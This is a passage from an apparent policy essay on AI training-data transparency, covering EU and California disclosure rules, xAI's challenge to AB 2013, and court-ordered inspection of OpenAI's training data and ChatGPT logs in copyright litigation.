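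A novelist whose small website falls in the other 90 percent won't find the site in the summary. Even for listed domains, the summary doesn't show which pages the developer used. European organizations of authors, performers and publishers complained in July 2025 that the Commission's measures, including the template, did not give them meaningful protection.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI released since January 2022 and requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on 12 topics, according to Goodwin's *xAI Challenges California's Training Data* (2026). The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. A developer can answer several of these in a sentence, such as "Yes, some of the data is copyrighted," without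 revealing whether a particular author's book was used.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit and criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company appealed. CAIDP, which supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected a decision later in the year.

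The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues in a brief defending the law that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) says disclosure would help people make informed choices. That may be true for someone choosing between chatbots, but an auditor needs records to test, and neither the European nor the Californian summaries contain any. The complaints from xAI and from authors are compatible, because a list of datasets could help a rival copy xAI's choices without telling an author whether the company used her work.

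### Searching OpenAI's data

Lawsuits have given outsiders closer access to training data than any disclosure law has. Authors and news publishers, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in cases that a federal court in New York now handles together. Under a 2024 agreement with the authors, their lawyers and experts could inspect training data at OpenAI's offices on a secured computer without internet access. They could take notes but could not copy the data into them or bring recording devices.

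OpenAI set up two virtual machines so that the news publishers' experts could search its training data for the publishers' articles. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had erased the results stored on one machine. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was intentional, but they still lost much of their work, which is a risk whenever the audited company runs the equipment.

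The publishers also asked for 20 million user conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers. OpenAI objected that handing over the conversations would invade its users' privacy. It offered instead to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and produce only those.

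Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. According to the National Law Review, she reasoned that conversations unrelated to the publishers could also matter because OpenAI claims fair use of their articles. She considered three safeguards enough to protect privacy: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order already restricted how the parties could use evidence. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* adds that the restrictions included an "attorneys' eyes only" condition.

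District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations.

A random sample lets the publishers estimate how often conversations reproduced their articles. If one conversation in 100,000 did, the sample would contain about 200 examples, along with the ordinary conversations needed to calculate the rate. OpenAI's proposed search would have supplied only the examples, and the publishers would have had to trust it to find them.

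The privacy objection is still reasonable, because removing identifiers probably isn't enough to make 20 million conversations anonymous. Lermen and colleagues' agent could identify forum users without their names, and people tell chatbots things they would not post on a forum. The users' privacy depends largely on the court order and on how securely the lawyers keep the files.

### What confidentiality duties and secure rooms add

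No technique can prevent recipients from passing on what they have seen, but a confidentiality duty discourages it. A lawyer who leaks evidence in breach of a court order risks penalties and her career. Because of that threat, a developer can show her actual training records, where she can look up a novel, check a label or find an illegal image.

Secure rooms protect the data even if someone is willing to break the rules. An auditor at a computer with no internet connection can't easily copy a whole dataset or match it against a voter register, though she can still remember a name. A room also makes a stand-in safer, because an attack that needs thousands of shadow models is hard to run on a machine that the developer or a neutral host controls.

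A contract doesn't bind someone who steals the data. The EDPB also does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore the contract. It accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical protection. A duty imposed by statute or a court should carry more weight, since the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence that they won't.
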